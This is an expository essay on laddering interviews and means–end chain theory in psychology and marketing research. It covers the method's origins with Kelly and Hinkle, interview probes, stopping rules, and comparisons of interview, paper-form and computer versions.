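# Means–end chains and laddering interviews: finding out what people value by asking why

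## Where laddering comes from and what it assumes

Laddering is an interview method for finding out what lies behind a preference. The interviewer starts from a feature that a person likes, asks "Why is that important to you?", and asks the same about each answer until the person has no further reason to give. The method came out of personal construct psychology in the 1960s, and market researchers made it their own about two decades later. Reynolds and Gutman (1988), in *Laddering Theory, Method, Analysis, and Interpretation*, give this example from one woman in a study of salty snacks:

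flavoured chip → strong taste → eat less → don't get fat → better figure → self-esteem

Each arrow stands for a why-question and its answer. She prefers the flavoured chip for its strong taste, she likes the strong taste because it makes her eat less, and so on up to self-esteem. A sales record would show only that she buys flavoured chips, and most readers would guess that she wants to eat more of them.

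The first two entries are attributes, meaning features of a product that a person notices. "Eat less", "don't get fat" and "better figure" are consequences, which she expects the attribute to bring about. Some consequences are practical, like eating less, and others are psychological, like feeling at ease in company. Self-esteem is a terminal value, an end she treats as worth having for itself, so the why-questions stop there. One respondent's whole sequence is a ladder. A means–end chain also runs from attributes to consequences to values, but researchers build it from many people's pooled answers, so it may not match any one person's ladder.

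### Kelly's constructs and the repertory grid

George Kelly, an American clinical psychologist, published *The Psychology of Personal Constructs* in 1955. He thought people work rather like scientists. In Winter's (2026) summary of the theory in *Personal Construct Psychology*, people form hypotheses about what will happen, test them, and either revise the ones that fail or try to keep the failure small. They build these hypotheses out of constructs, which are two-sided distinctions, such as "exciting or dull", that a person uses to make sense of things. Both sides matter, because "honest" means something different to a person whose opposite is "sly" than to one whose opposite is "tactful". Kelly also held that each construct applies only to a limited set of things (its range of convenience), and that each person's constructs form a hierarchy.

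To find out a person's constructs, Kelly had the psychologist show them three items and ask how two of them are alike and different from the third. Reynolds and Gutman explain the task to their respondents with a Lincoln Continental, a Mustang and a Cadillac. One person might pair the Lincoln with the Mustang because Ford makes both and General Motors makes the Cadillac. Another might pair the Lincoln with the Cadillac because both are big. Neither answer is wrong, and the psychologist learns which distinction came to mind.

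After several groups of three, the psychologist has a list of constructs, and the person then rates or ranks every item on every construct. The resulting table is the repertory grid. Winter reports a 1985 count which found that 96 per cent of published empirical studies in personal construct psychology used the grid.

The grid shows which constructs go together. If a respondent rates every big car as luxurious and every small one as plain, size and luxury are closely related for her. But the ratings don't show whether she wants a big car because it is luxurious, or wants luxury for some further reason unrelated to size. Kelly had said that constructs form a hierarchy, but the grid, his best-known instrument, put them all side by side in a table.

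### Hinkle's theory of implication

Dennis Hinkle was Kelly's doctoral student at Ohio State University. He reportedly told Kelly that Kelly had never made clear what a personal construct was, and Kelly suggested that Hinkle sort it out. *Hinkle's theory of construct implications*, an entry by the psychologist Fay Fransella in the Internet Encyclopaedia of Personal Construct Psychology, recounts this exchange and describes the 1965 dissertation that resulted.

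Hinkle's answer was that a construct's meaning lies in what it implies and what implies it. On the snack ladder, "strong taste" implies "eat less", which implies "don't get fat". In Hinkle's terms, "don't get fat" is a superordinate implication of "eat less" because it is higher on the ladder, and "strong taste" is a subordinate one because it is lower. He proposed the total number of both kinds as a measure of how meaningful a construct is to a person. He also used implications to define words whose meaning changes with the setting. "Honest", for example, probably implies different things about criminals than about friends, and Hinkle took the implications that stay the same in both settings as the construct's proper meaning.

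Hinkle derived a theory of change from this. Kelly had written that a person chooses whichever side of a construct offers more room to extend and define his system. Hinkle restated that as choosing the side that promises more implications. People should then resist switching to the opposite side of a construct when they would lose implications by doing so, and should switch fairly easily when both sides carry about the same number or neither carries many. Constructs near the top of the hierarchy carry many implications, so they should be the hardest to change.

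To test this he needed to find the high constructs, and he devised three procedures, which he tried on 28 people.

The upward why-question came first. Each person compared three people, themselves and two acquaintances, until they had produced ten constructs. For each construct, Hinkle asked which side the person would rather be described by and why, then asked the same question about the answer. This produced ten more constructs, supposedly higher ones. Hinkle had no catchy name for the procedure. Don Bannister and Miller Mair named it "laddering" in a 1968 book, according to the Internet Encyclopaedia of Personal Construct Psychology's *Laddering*.

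For the implications grid, the person considered each of the twenty constructs in turn and said which of the other nineteen they would probably also change on if they changed on that one, making 380 judgements in all. Fransella (2003) points out in *Implications grid* that this grid, unlike Kelly's, contains no items to rate. The person states directly how the constructs bear on one another.

In the resistance-to-change test, the person saw the constructs two at a time, 190 pairs in all, and chose which they would rather stay the same on if they had to change on one of them. The answers can be checked for consistency, because somebody who would give up A to keep B, and B to keep C, should also give up A to keep C.

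As Hinkle had predicted, the laddered constructs had more implications and resisted change more than the ones he had started from, and the two rankings agreed closely. Some agreement was to be expected, since in both procedures the same person imagines changing on the same constructs. Fransella cites later studies in support, including her own work with people who stutter. But Bell, Caputi and Miller (2016) re-analysed the original 28 grids in *Modeling hierarchical relationships in Hinkle's implications grid data* and concluded that the laddered constructs were not necessarily the higher ones.

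Every step of a ladder in this tradition has two contrasting sides. The encyclopaedia's entry on laddering describes research by Dušan Stojnov and colleagues, published in 1997, in which Serbs laddered the construct "war or peace". Their answers included "choosing to be yourself" as against "losing your being", and "surviving" as against "being slaughtered". An interviewer who wrote down only the preferred side would learn that these respondents linked war with survival, but would miss that they linked peace with being slaughtered.

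### How marketing took the method over

Market researchers already used the repertory grid to map how buyers see a market, replacing people with products and character traits with product features (Bell, 2003). Laddering was supposed to go further and show how those features serve buyers' values. Reynolds and Gutman contrast it with the large surveys of the time, which sorted people into groups by their general values so that advertisers could target a group. They mention the lone bull of the brokerage Merrill Lynch, meant for people who want to break from the herd and get ahead. Such a survey can establish that a customer cares about achievement, but not how a particular feature of a particular product serves it.

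The theory behind the marketing version is Jonathan Gutman's means–end model of 1982. The means are products and their attributes, and the ends are states that people value, such as happiness or security. Gutman could draw on the work of the social psychologist Milton Rokeach for the ends. Rokeach's *The Nature of Human Values* (1973) distinguishes instrumental values, which are ways of behaving, such as being honest or ambitious, from terminal values, which are states of life worth reaching, such as freedom or a comfortable life. The snack ladder ends on one of Rokeach's terminal values, self-respect, which he glosses as "self-esteem".

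Reynolds and Gutman also stress the model's kinship with expectancy-value theory, an account of attitudes that they trace to Milton Rosenberg's work of 1956. Its core idea fits in one line:

$$A = \sum_i p_i v_i$$

Here $A$ is a person's attitude to an option, $p_i$ is how strongly she expects the option to bring about outcome $i$, and $v_i$ is how much that outcome matters to her. Someone who firmly expects strong-tasting chips to make her eat less, and who cares a lot about eating less, will tend to favour them. As Reynolds and Gutman describe it, means–end theory adds the reason why an outcome matters. The $v$ of "eat less" comes from the $v$ of "don't get fat", which comes from something further up the chain, and only the terminal value matters for its own sake. A ladder includes neither $p$ nor $v$, so it shows that a woman connects eating less with her figure, but not how sure she is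 of the connection or how much she cares.

Laddering changed in several ways when marketers adopted it. Hinkle asked people how they would like to be described, whereas marketers ask them which product they prefer. Marketers still check that the opening distinction has two sides, but they ladder upwards from the preferred side, and their published ladders show only one side at every level. They also pool the answers of many customers, whereas Kelly wanted to understand one client at a time.

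Bell observes that the marketing literature often cites Kelly but never Hinkle, to whom the credit for laddering belongs. "Never" may be too strong for a literature this size, but the pattern is easy to find. Reynolds and Gutman credit Kelly with the comparison of threes, but for laddering they cite their own 1979 paper. In *Methodological considerations on the means-end chain analysis revisited*, Kilwinger and van Dam (2021) name Kelly, Rokeach and William Scott's work on cognitive structure among the theory's psychological roots, but not Hinkle. One likely reason is that Hinkle's dissertation was never published, and most readers know it only through Bannister and Mair's summary.

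Marketers lost two of Hinkle's three procedures as well as the name. They adopted the first, asking why, but not the second and third, which checked whether the answers to the first really stood higher in the hierarchy. The "implication matrix" of marketing research sounds like Hinkle's implications grid, but it only counts how often each coded answer leads to each other one in the ladders already collected, so it offers no independent evidence about their order.

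### A wider category is not an end

The meaning of "higher" also shifted, with little notice. When Kelly called one construct higher than another, he meant that it included the other. He allowed two ways for this to happen, which are described in *Superordinate constructs*, an entry in the Internet Encyclopaedia of Personal Construct Psychology. A higher construct may extend the division that the lower one makes, as "good or bad" extends "intelligent or stupid" when a person counts intelligence as a good thing. Or it may cut across that division, as "evaluative or descriptive" does by putting both "intelligent" and "stupid" on the evaluative side. Critics have called Kelly's account muddled, and one of them, M. Husain, argued that Kelly never gave a proper example of a construct that includes another construct as one of its elements.

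Neither relation is that of a means to an end. A dachshund is a kind of dog, and no one keeps a dachshund in order to bring about a dog. A dachshund is always a dog, but the woman in the snack study could eat less and still gain weight. Means also have substitutes. If swimming gave her the figure she wants, she could go back to plain chips, whereas a dachshund has to be a dog. A chain of categories holds however long it is, but a chain of means becomes less reliable as it gets longer. If each of the five steps in her ladder held 90% of the time, given the step before, the flavoured chip would lead to self-esteem by this route about 59% of the time.

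A means–end ladder violates the strict form of the second of Kelly's senses. In a formal 1990 paper, which the same encyclopaedia entry describes, Gabriele Chiari and colleagues showed that if one construct stands under another, everything on both sides of the lower construct falls on the same side of the higher one. On a means–end ladder, the two sides of the lower construct must fall on opposite sides of the higher one. Flavoured chips lead to eating less and plain ones, presumably, to eating more. If both led to the same result, the respondent would have no reason to prefer either.

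Hinkle's word "implies" covers both relations. Being a dachshund implies being a dog, and eating less implies, more or less, not getting fat. This is probably why the shift drew so little attention. Which construct ranks higher is also open to dispute. The Internet Encyclopaedia of Personal Construct Psychology's *Hierarchical construing* notes that Hinkle put the implied construct on top, while in an earlier scheme by William Hays the implying construct was more important.

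Asking why can bring out either a wider category or a consequence. Someone asked why it matters that a friend is punctual may answer "because it's part of being considerate", which names a wider category, or "because then I don't stand about in the cold", which names a consequence. An interviewer would write either answer on the next rung. Gutman's own model allows for both, because in it consumers sort products into categories with their ends in mind. A woman who is watching her figure, for example, may divide snacks into those she can stop eating and those she can't. A finished ladder can therefore switch from one relation to the other partway up without any mark to show where.

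### What the method takes for granted

To read a ladder as a finding about somebody's motives, a researcher has to assume a good deal.

One assumption is that people's reasons exist before the interview. *Case Study Research on Means-End Laddering Chains* (2016) describes the theory as proposing that memory stores knowledge in a hierarchy, with concrete thoughts about products linked to more abstract thoughts about consequences and values. Van Rekom and Wierenga (2002), in *Means-End Relations*, object that researchers have assumed this hierarchy without investigating it. They compare it with an alternative from cognitive psychology, in which people have networks of linked ideas with no top or bottom. Kelly's views also fit poorly with a theory based on memory, since Winter quotes him as wanting "no part of cognitive theory". Similarly, Butt (1995), in *Ordinal relationships between constructs*,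 argues that laddering often fails to reach higher constructs, and blames the habit of treating a construct system as a thing in the head that controls behaviour.

Laddering also assumes that people's reasons run in order from concrete to abstract. A neat ladder is poor evidence for this, because each question asks for the reason behind the last answer. This pushes the answers towards the abstract and puts them in a line, whether or not the person's thoughts are arranged that way.

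The links are also supposed to be causal, which involves two claims. The first is that the respondent believes a strong taste makes her eat less. The ladder can record this belief correctly even if the belief is mistaken. The second is that she buys the chips because of this belief and because she wants self-esteem. The second claim is the one that matters to an advertiser, and it could be false even if she believes every link in the ladder. She might buy the chips out of habit and see the connection with her figure only when somebody asks.

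Finally, laddering assumes that people can report their reasons. Reynolds and Gutman admit that respondents often have no ready answer, and they advise interviewers to help, for instance by asking what would happen if the attribute were missing. They say the respondent then discovers a "nonconscious" reason. The method also assumes that this reason was in memory all along, but a reason that someone works out on the spot, with help, may be new.

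It is also hard to interpret a link that interviewees don't mention. Kilwinger and van Dam imagine two groups of farmers who both link low pesticide use to saving money, while only one group also links it to health. The other group may care less about health, or may not know that pesticides can harm them. Or its members might be organic growers who never think about pesticide levels, which would put the matter outside the range of their constructs. Each explanation draws on a different theory behind means–end analysis, and the ladders alone give no reason to prefer one over another.

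## Running the interview

Fay Fransella notes in the Internet Encyclopaedia of Personal Construct Psychology that laddering has no formal instructions. The nearest thing to a manual is Reynolds and Gutman's 1988 article, which covers the process from the interviewer's opening remarks to the finished ladder. Its running example is the wine cooler, a bottled mix of wine and fruit juice popular in America at the time. Reynolds and Gutman describe the dialogues as verbatim, but they label the wine-cooler data and map hypothetical, and every dialogue ends at a value, so it is safest to read the dialogues as teaching examples that show the technique working.

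### Before the first why

The interviewer starts by telling the respondent that there are no right or wrong answers, that she is the expert, and that the interviewer only wants to learn how she sees these products. Reynolds and Gutman also suggest warning the respondent that many of the questions will seem obvious or even stupid, because the interviewer has to follow certain guidelines. This makes the interviewer look slightly vulnerable, which helps later, when the questions become personal. The interviewer should avoid showing approval or surprise, because respondents adjust their answers to these reactions. Veludo-de-Oliveira, Ikeda and Campomar, in *Laddering in the practice of marketing research*, add that the interviewer should explain the procedure beforehand and say how long it will take.

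The why-questions start from differences between products, so the respondent first has to name some. Reynolds and Gutman describe three ways to elicit these differences, and their interviews generally use at least two. In one, taken from Kelly, the respondent compares products three at a time. Each respondent in the wine-cooler interviews sees five groups of three brands and has to look for a new difference if she repeats one.

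A second way is to have her rank the brands and then ask what makes the first better than the second. The interviewer can also ask about brands she likes but seldom buys. In a study of snack chips, this question led people to talk about how they stop themselves from eating too many.

The third way is to ask about occasions. In a study of fast-food restaurants, respondents compared restaurants three at a time and named distinctions such as hamburgers versus chicken, but asking why these mattered produced nothing useful. The researchers then asked respondents when and with whom they ate at such places, and repeated the comparison with one of those occasions in mind. A mother might imagine wanting to stop for lunch on the way home from shopping with her children. Her choice of restaurant then has more to do with her life than with the meat it serves.

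Anything the respondent doesn't mention at this stage is likely to stay missing, because the later questions only move up from the answers already given. In *Conducting Consistent Laddering Interviews Using CLAD*, Korenini (2012) compares the result to an account of safe driving that covers only checking the rear-view mirror.

For each distinction, the interviewer makes sure the respondent has named both sides and asks which they prefer. This is usually easy. For example, a respondent who distinguishes 12-ounce from 16-ounce bottles says he always buys the smaller one. Sometimes a respondent can't choose because both sides have drawbacks. For such cases, Fransella mentions "dialectical laddering", a variant by the psychologist Robert Neimeyer.

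Respondents can typically name only 10 to 12 distinctions for one kind of product, which is still too many to ladder in one sitting. The interviewer either picks some, based on the research question and what is already known about the market, or lists them all on a card and has the respondent rate their importance. An interview yields two or three ladders at best, so the interviewer never asks why about most distinctions. Reynolds and Gutman present the two methods as equally good, but an interviewer who picks from prior knowledge is likely to hear mostly about things that already seemed important, while the card at least leaves the choice to the respondent.

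### Asking why and writing down the answer

In the wine-cooler dialogues, the interviewer often asks what the benefit of something is instead of why it is important. Some practitioners would drop the word "why" altogether. *Dolphins, Volcanoes, and Insights* (2025), published in QRCA Views, a magazine for qualitative researchers, argues that "why" can sound like a judgement and recommends questions that begin with "what" or "how". But asking for the benefit of something presupposes that it has one. When the interviewer asks about the benefit of carbonation, the respondent replies that there isn't any.

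The *User guide to means-end chain analysis*, which the agricultural research network CGIAR published for studies of farmers and traders, is much stricter. The interviewer may ask only which option the person prefers and why that is important. This rules out every probe described below.

As the ladder rises, the conversation moves from the product to the person. Reynolds and Gutman intend this, and they remark that respondents tend to notice at some point that they are no longer talking about the product. The interviewer also has to notice when an answer no longer belongs to the ladder. Korenini imagines a conversation about the weight of winter sports equipment that drifts to the weather up north. The weather is related to winter sports but isn't a reason for wanting light skis. The interviewer then goes back to the last answer that belonged and asks again from there.

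Afterwards the researcher condenses the exchange into a summary ladder and labels each entry as an attribute, a consequence or a value. One respondent, who drinks coolers at weekend parties, explains at some length that they are filling and contain less alcohol than mixed drinks, that he doesn't want to make a fool of himself, and that he likes talking to friends and hopes people will invite him again. Reynolds and Gutman reduce this to:

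less alcohol/filling → avoid getting drunk → socialize → sense of belonging

### When the respondent has no answer

This respondent needed help to get to "belonging". When the interviewer first asked him why less alcohol was a good thing among friends, he said he had never thought about it. Reynolds and Gutman regard respondents' not having an answer as one of the two basic problems of laddering (the other is that questions become too personal) and offer several probes for it.

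The interviewer asks the partygoer about **a real occasion**, the last time he drank a cooler at such a party. He says it was the previous weekend, when he knew he would be drinking for a long time and didn't want to get drunk. He hadn't mentioned pacing himself when asked the general question. Once he does, the rest of the ladder follows quickly.

Another respondent likes a cooler after work for its full-bodied taste, and when pressed says only that he enjoys it. The interviewer asks him to **imagine not having a cooler** and say what he would drink instead. He says he would drink light beer, but once he starts on beer he finds it hard to stop, and then he falls asleep early and misses his chance to talk to his wife. This question brings up a rival product and a problem he hadn't mentioned, but it also changes the subject from taste to self-control. The summary ladder still starts from the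 full-bodied taste, although he never connected the taste with being able to stop drinking. It also includes "less alcohol" and, in brackets, "consume less alcohol", neither of which he said.

The buyer of 12-ounce bottles says he buys them out of habit, so the interviewer asks **why not** the 16-ounce size. He explains that it is too much for him, so it gets warm and he throws the rest away, which annoys him because he is in charge of the family budget. The question brings out what is wrong with the alternative, which someone who always buys the same thing has little reason to mention. The summary ladder therefore starts from the larger bottle, which he rejects. Jankowicz (1999), in an email headed *Re: laddering*, recommends the same technique when someone gets stuck. It is one reason to establish both sides of a distinction at the start.

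A woman who drinks coolers in bars says she just orders them. The interviewer invites **a comparison with her past** by asking whether her habits have changed over the last couple of years. She answers that in college there was only beer, but now she has a career and goes out with co-workers, and the cooler's bottle and label look more feminine. She wants to look sophisticated and to be like her colleagues. The interviewer learns about her new job through the comparison, and the job explains why the look of a bottle began to matter to her.

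The probe about **other people** gives the weakest result. A respondent drinks coolers at a friend's house because the friend has them. The interviewer asks why the friends serve them. The respondent guesses that they want to impress their guests with an expensive drink, and that this is probably connected with their self-esteem. The summary ladder runs from "expensive" through "quality", "impress others" and "status symbol" to "self-esteem". This ladder is one person's guess about somebody else, and it leaves out the respondent's own reason, that the coolers were there. Veludo-de-Oliveira, Ikeda and Campomar (2006) claim in *Discussing Laddering Application by the Means-End Chain Theory* that people asked about others express their own feelings, which may often be true, but this dialogue gives no evidence of it.

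The interviewer uses the last two probes, **silence** and **repeating back**, with the respondent who saw no benefit in carbonation and had no particular reason for liking it. The interviewer stays silent until the respondent says that the bubbles make the drink crisp and refreshing. The respondent later adds that it quenches thirst after mowing the lawn and is a pick-me-up. Because "pick-me-up" is vague, the interviewer repeats it and asks what it means, and the respondent explains that it means a reward for finishing a chore.

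These two probes suggest less to the respondent than the others do. An interviewer who mentions a substitute drink or a friend's motives chooses what the respondent thinks about next. But even when the interviewer stays silent, the respondent can tell that "no particular reason" is not an acceptable answer.

### When the questions become too personal

A respondent may know the answer but not want to give it. Reynolds and Gutman list the signs: rephrasing the question at the same or a lower level ("waffling"), saying she doesn't know, falling silent, arguing around the issue, or criticising the interview or the interviewer. Respondents who have no answer can show several of the same signs, so the interviewer has to judge which problem it is. The Association for Qualitative Research warns in its glossary that laddering can be very intrusive and stressful.

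The most common remedy is to note the subject and come back to it later. The interviewer can also move the conversation into the third person, as with the friends' party. Reynolds and Gutman's "most dangerous option" is for the interviewer to reveal a personal fact, "typically fabricated", that makes the respondent feel less inhibited by comparison.

They don't say what the danger is, but one clear problem is that the interviewer has promised to be a neutral recorder and is now lying to someone to get her to confide. The lie also suggests an answer. If the interviewer claims to drink to fit in and the respondent then says she does too, nobody can tell whether she felt freed to admit it or was being polite. A polite answer would be a demand effect, a change in an answer caused by what the respondent thinks the interviewer wants. *Discussing Laddering Application*, by Veludo-de-Oliveira and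 colleagues, passes on the advice to reveal a personal fact to build rapport, but leaves out that the fact is usually invented.

Some interviews produce no complete ladder whatever the interviewer tries. Reynolds and Gutman report that about three-quarters of respondents give two or three ladders, and that the remaining quarter can't go beyond one. Getting from the distinctions to the final ladders takes 60 to 75 minutes. They present these figures as typical but cite no particular study. At those rates, respondents would average between 1.75 and 2.5 ladders each, so the sample they use to illustrate the analysis, with 125 ladders from 50 respondents, is at the top of that range. Interviewing those 50 people would take 50 to 63 hours.

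### When to stop

Interviewers use two rules for ending a ladder, which sometimes give different stopping points. In personal construct psychology, the ladder ends when the person can give no further answer. The consumer researcher Brian Wansink has the interviewer keep asking until a personal value appears. Veludo-de-Oliveira and colleagues, who cite Wansink, report both rules and see no conflict, because they assume that a person who can no longer explain a preference has reached a value.

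Korenini describes an interview that the first rule would have ended too early. A teacher of Slovene compared four textbooks and named four distinctions, such as whether a book often deals with real-life situations. All four led to "an efficient way of learning the language", and when the interviewer asked why that mattered, she said it was self-evident. At that point the interview had produced five constructs. The interviewer then asked her to be more specific about "efficient", and she replaced it with four narrower ideas, including a simple way of learning new words and a faster way of learning grammar. From there she moved up the ladder to students finding it easier to act independently and to socialise. With some questions that went down the ladder as well, the interview produced seventeen constructs. This is a single case, reported by the inventor of the software that guided the interview,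 but it shows that people can say "it just is" because their last answer was too broad to explain.

"I just enjoy it", "out of habit" or "no particular reason" can mean that the person has never thought about why, or that she has reached something she wants for its own sake. Reynolds and Gutman's interviewer always assumes that there is more to find and follows each of these answers with another probe.

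A repeated answer is ambiguous too, because the respondent may have nothing to add, may be avoiding the question, or may mean something new by similar words. The simplest check is to ask how the two answers differ. In Korenini's interview, the teacher rated the textbooks almost the same for "act independently" and "socialise", but she explained that only the first involves dealing with institutions.

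When a person's reasons form a circle, any stopping point is arbitrary. Suppose a man wants to be fit because it makes him confident, and wants to be confident because it keeps him going to the gym, which keeps him fit. He may be right about both. An interviewer who starts from fitness and stops before the reasons repeat will put confidence at the top of the man's ladder, while one who starts from confidence will put fitness there.

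Irritation is a reason to stop asking, but it doesn't show that the ladder is complete. Repetitive questions make people lose patience, and Veludo-de-Oliveira and colleagues advise interviewers not to force anyone. A respondent who gets annoyed after the third "why" may have a fourth answer that she doesn't want to share.

The remaining rule is to stop at a value. Reynolds and Gutman expect the interviewer to know means–end theory thoroughly and to classify answers as they come. If a ladder gets no higher after a fair amount of time, the interviewer should drop it or return to it later. The interviewer therefore decides when a ladder is finished by their own idea of a value, and may stop too early or too late.

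The interviewer may keep asking why after the respondent has already named an end. The man with the full-bodied cooler said that he just enjoyed it, and *Discussing Laddering Application*, by Veludo-de-Oliveira and colleagues, lists enjoyment among its examples of values. The interviewer could therefore have put "enjoyment" at the top of the ladder and stopped, but kept asking until the man reached "good family life".

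The interviewer may also stop too soon. The interviewer doesn't ask the man with the small bottles why it matters to spend the family's money well, because responsibility to one's family already sounds like a value. The carbonation ladder is odder. It has "reward" leading up to "completing a chore (accomplishment)", but the drink can't help complete the chore, because the lawn is already mown when the respondent opens the bottle. If the interviewer had asked why a reward matters, the answer might have been rest or pleasure.

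If an interviewer follows this rule, finished ladders will always end in values, so the interviewer can't cite this as evidence for means–end theory. It would help if interviewers recorded whether each ladder ended because the respondent had no more to say, because she refused to continue, because time ran out, or because the interviewer recognised a value. The published ladders in the wine-cooler example don't include this information.

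### Answers that fork

People often give two reasons at once. The man who drinks coolers after work said that they fill him up, which makes it easy to stop drinking. He also said that he then eats less dinner. The interviewer followed up on the drinking, so the answer about dinner doesn't appear on any ladder. Asking about dinner might have produced a quite different ladder, since for the woman in the snack study, eating less led to a better figure and to self-esteem.

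Two attributes can also lead to the same answer. The woman in the bar said that the bottle and the label both look feminine. Her summary ladder puts "bottle shape" above "fancy label", which wrongly implies that the label led to the shape. For the partygoer, Reynolds and Gutman put two attributes on one line, separated by a slash, which avoids implying that one led to the other.

According to Korenini, Hinkle already knew that ladders diverge and converge. An interviewer can follow one branch to the top, then go back to the fork and follow the other, and Reynolds and Gutman allow several ladders per respondent. But an interview has time for about three, and if every answer had two reasons, five why-questions along each branch would lead to 32 different tops. In practice the interviewer chooses which reason to pursue, and the other is usually lost.

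Separate ladders also fail to show how reasons combine. Korenini gives the example of someone who expects wealthy people to wear expensive clothes, except when they are stingy. Two ladders, one from wealth and one from stinginess, would not show that stinginess overrides wealth. His method records a network instead, and the respondent rates on a five-point scale how important each construct is to the one above it. This is an improvement, but it requires a computer during the interview, and a session can last more than two hours even on a narrow topic.

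A fork is most awkward when one branch counts in favour of the product and the other against it. On one wine-cooler ladder, a high price suggests quality and impresses guests. The man in charge of the family budget would presumably see the same price as a waste of money, and one person could easily hold both views. Veludo-de-Oliveira and colleagues observe that interviewers mostly ask about a product's good features and seldom about its bad ones. They suggest building separate negative chains from what the respondent dislikes, though a respondent who is torn would still have to say which chain matters more to her.

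## Choosing between an interview, a questionnaire and a computer

A laddering interview takes about an hour, so large samples are expensive. At the pace Reynolds and Gutman give, 300 interviews would take 300 to 375 hours, not counting transcription. *Diagnosing Means-End Structures to Determine the Degree of Potential Marketing Program Standardization* (Botschen and Hemetsberger, 1998) examines whether a company could market one line of clothing the same way in Austria, Germany and Italy. Botschen and Hemetsberger needed ladders from 300 people and used a paper-and-pencil version of the method.

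The consumer researchers Klaus and Suzanne Grunert distinguished soft from hard laddering in 1995. In soft laddering, the respondent talks freely and the researcher works out the ladders afterwards. In hard laddering, the respondent must produce one ladder at a time in a fixed order, usually on a form or a screen. Reynolds and Phillips found that about a quarter of the laddering studies in academic journals used some kind of hard laddering (cited in Cardoso Sobrinho, Barros Vilas Boas and colleagues, 2010, *Uma comparação entre as técnicas hard e soft laddering*). They were uneasy about this because they suspected that interviews would have given different results.

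### What the respondent does

An open interview can also be held online. In *Designing and Conducting Online Interviews to Investigate Interesting Consumer Phenomena*, Gruber, Szmigin and colleagues laddered 22 users of Apple's iPod by instant messenger. They recruited them through a web survey of 2,472 people, choosing people whose friends tend to follow their advice on music players. Nobody had to travel, and the chat program saved the transcripts, so there were no recordings to type up.

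Gruber and colleagues also expected less bias, because the respondent can't see the interviewer's face or hear a tone of voice, but they had no face-to-face group to test this against. An interviewer at a keyboard still decides which answer to follow up and when to stop. Respondents can also rewrite an answer before sending it. Gruber and colleagues count this as an advantage because it improves the grammar, but the deleted version may be more candid.

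A respondent filling in a paper form also has to do the interviewer's work. Cardoso Sobrinho and colleagues gave business students in the Brazilian city of Rio Verde a form about their university. In the first column, each student listed one to four attributes of the university, such as its library or its teaching staff. Beside each attribute was a row of boxes with the words "which is important to you because...". The student filled these in order, each time explaining why the previous entry mattered. Nobody probed vague answers or noticed when a student strayed from the task.

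A computer version can work in the same way, except that the program can repeat the last answer in the next question and refuse to go on until the respondent types something. It can't tell when a question has become too personal. *Advanced*, a help page for one laddering program, explains that the designers made that program stop after two levels for this reason. With the woman in the snack study, it would have gone from the flavoured chip to "strong taste" and "eat less" and then stopped, so the researcher would have learned nothing about her figure or her self-esteem.

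The association pattern technique, studied in ter Hofstede, Audenaert and colleagues (1998), *An investigation into the association pattern technique*, gives the respondent two ready-made tables. The first pairs attributes with consequences, and she ticks every cell where she thinks the attribute leads to the consequence. The second pairs the same consequences with values, and she fills it in the same way. Researchers usually class the technique as hard laddering, although nobody asks the respondent "why" and she never gives a ladder.

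The tables make it easier to interpret a link that a respondent would not have mentioned in an interview. A table for farmers has a cell for the link between "low pesticide use" and "better for health", and each farmer has to consider it even if he would not have thought of it himself. Groups are also easy to compare because every respondent judges the same links.

But the researcher has to know the possible answers beforehand, and a reason missing from the tables can't appear in the results. The tables also have no place to record a link between two consequences. The snack ladder has three consequences in a row, "eat less", "don't get fat" and "better figure", and a respondent could tick all three without showing that one leads to the next.

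Joining the two tables can produce chains that nobody has in mind. Suppose a man thinks that less alcohol helps him socialise, which gives him a sense of belonging, and that a fancy label also helps him socialise, which raises his self-esteem. He ticks two cells in each table. Since both attributes lead to "socialise" and "socialise" leads to both values, the tables yield four chains, including one from less alcohol to self-esteem. To treat all four as his, the researcher has to assume that the value a consequence serves doesn't depend on the attribute that produced it.

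The tables also grow quickly. The interviews in Rio Verde produced 12 attributes, 25 consequences and 5 values, which would need 300 cells for attributes and consequences and another 125 for consequences and values. Few people will consider 425 cells with care. In *Now is the time to embrace interactive electronic applications*, Diedericks, Erasmus and Donoghue (2020) reviewed the studies that used the technique and recommended an interactive electronic version. In *Digitally Customized and Interactive Laddering*, Konu and Sorakunnas (2022) tried a digital version, customised to the respondent, with 956 visitors to Finnish national parks. A program can, for example, leave out every attribute the respondent has already called unimportant.

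### Comparing interviews with forms

The comparison using Brazilian students is the most fully reported. Ten students had an interview and thirty filled in the paper form, in two groups of fifteen. The researchers discarded four forms because those students had misunderstood the task.

| | Interview | Paper form |
|---|---|---|
| Usable respondents | 10 | 26 |
| Ladders | 53 | 59 |
| Ladders per respondent | 5.3 | 2.3 |
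| Different answers after coding | 42 | 42 |
| Respondents with at least one ladder that reached a value | 10 (100%) | 15 (58%) |
| Time with respondents | 15 to 20 minutes each | at most 25 minutes per group |
| Time to transcribe | about 2 hours each | none |

The formats differed most in how many people reached a value. Every interviewed student did, but only 15 of the 26 who used the form did. Of the 59 ladders on the forms, only 23 reached a value. The samples are small, but if the format made no difference and the groups were otherwise alike, a gap this large between the two groups of students would occur by chance in only about one in sixty such comparisons (Fisher's exact test).

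Cardoso Sobrinho and colleagues attribute the gap to the lack of an interviewer, and conclude that the form, as they used it, was a poor way to find out what the students valued. The interviewer surely made a difference, but the interviews may not have uncovered deeper reasons. The interviewer was trying to get each student to name a value, and used Reynolds and Gutman's probes on those who got stuck. A score of 100% may reflect the interviewer's persistence as much as the students' reasons.

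The instructions for the form probably widened the gap as well. To show the students how to fill it in, the researcher held up a digital camera and said he had bought it because it was light, which made it easier to carry, so he didn't get tired. This example ends at a consequence, so students who followed it would stop at one too, even though he had also told them that something personal lies behind every feature of a product. An example that ended at a value might have raised the share of ladders that reached one above 39%, with no extra work.

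The formats differed less in content. Both produced 42 different answers after coding, including five values each. Social recognition, a sense of accomplishment and being capable appeared in both. The interviews also produced pleasure and family security, while the forms produced self-respect and equality. The researchers took the equal totals as a sign that interviews are more productive, since ten interviewees had supplied as many different answers as twenty-six people filling in forms. This overstates the advantage, because later respondents mostly repeat earlier answers, so the number of different answers grows more slowly than the number of people.

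The forms saved the researchers a great deal of time. The ten interviews took roughly 23 hours including transcription, while the researchers collected all thirty forms in 50 minutes. They lost some of that saving when they coded the forms, because the students' entries were short and nobody could ask what they meant, so the researchers had to guess more. The forms did not save the students any time. A student might spend 25 minutes on a form, longer than any of the interviews.

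The usual standard, from Reynolds and Gutman, is two or three ladders in 60 to 75 minutes, but the Brazilian interviewer got more than five in a third of that time or less. The researchers may have counted each branch of a forked answer as a separate ladder, or the students may have already thought about their choice of university. Either way, the ratio of 5.3 ladders to 2.3 may not hold in other studies.

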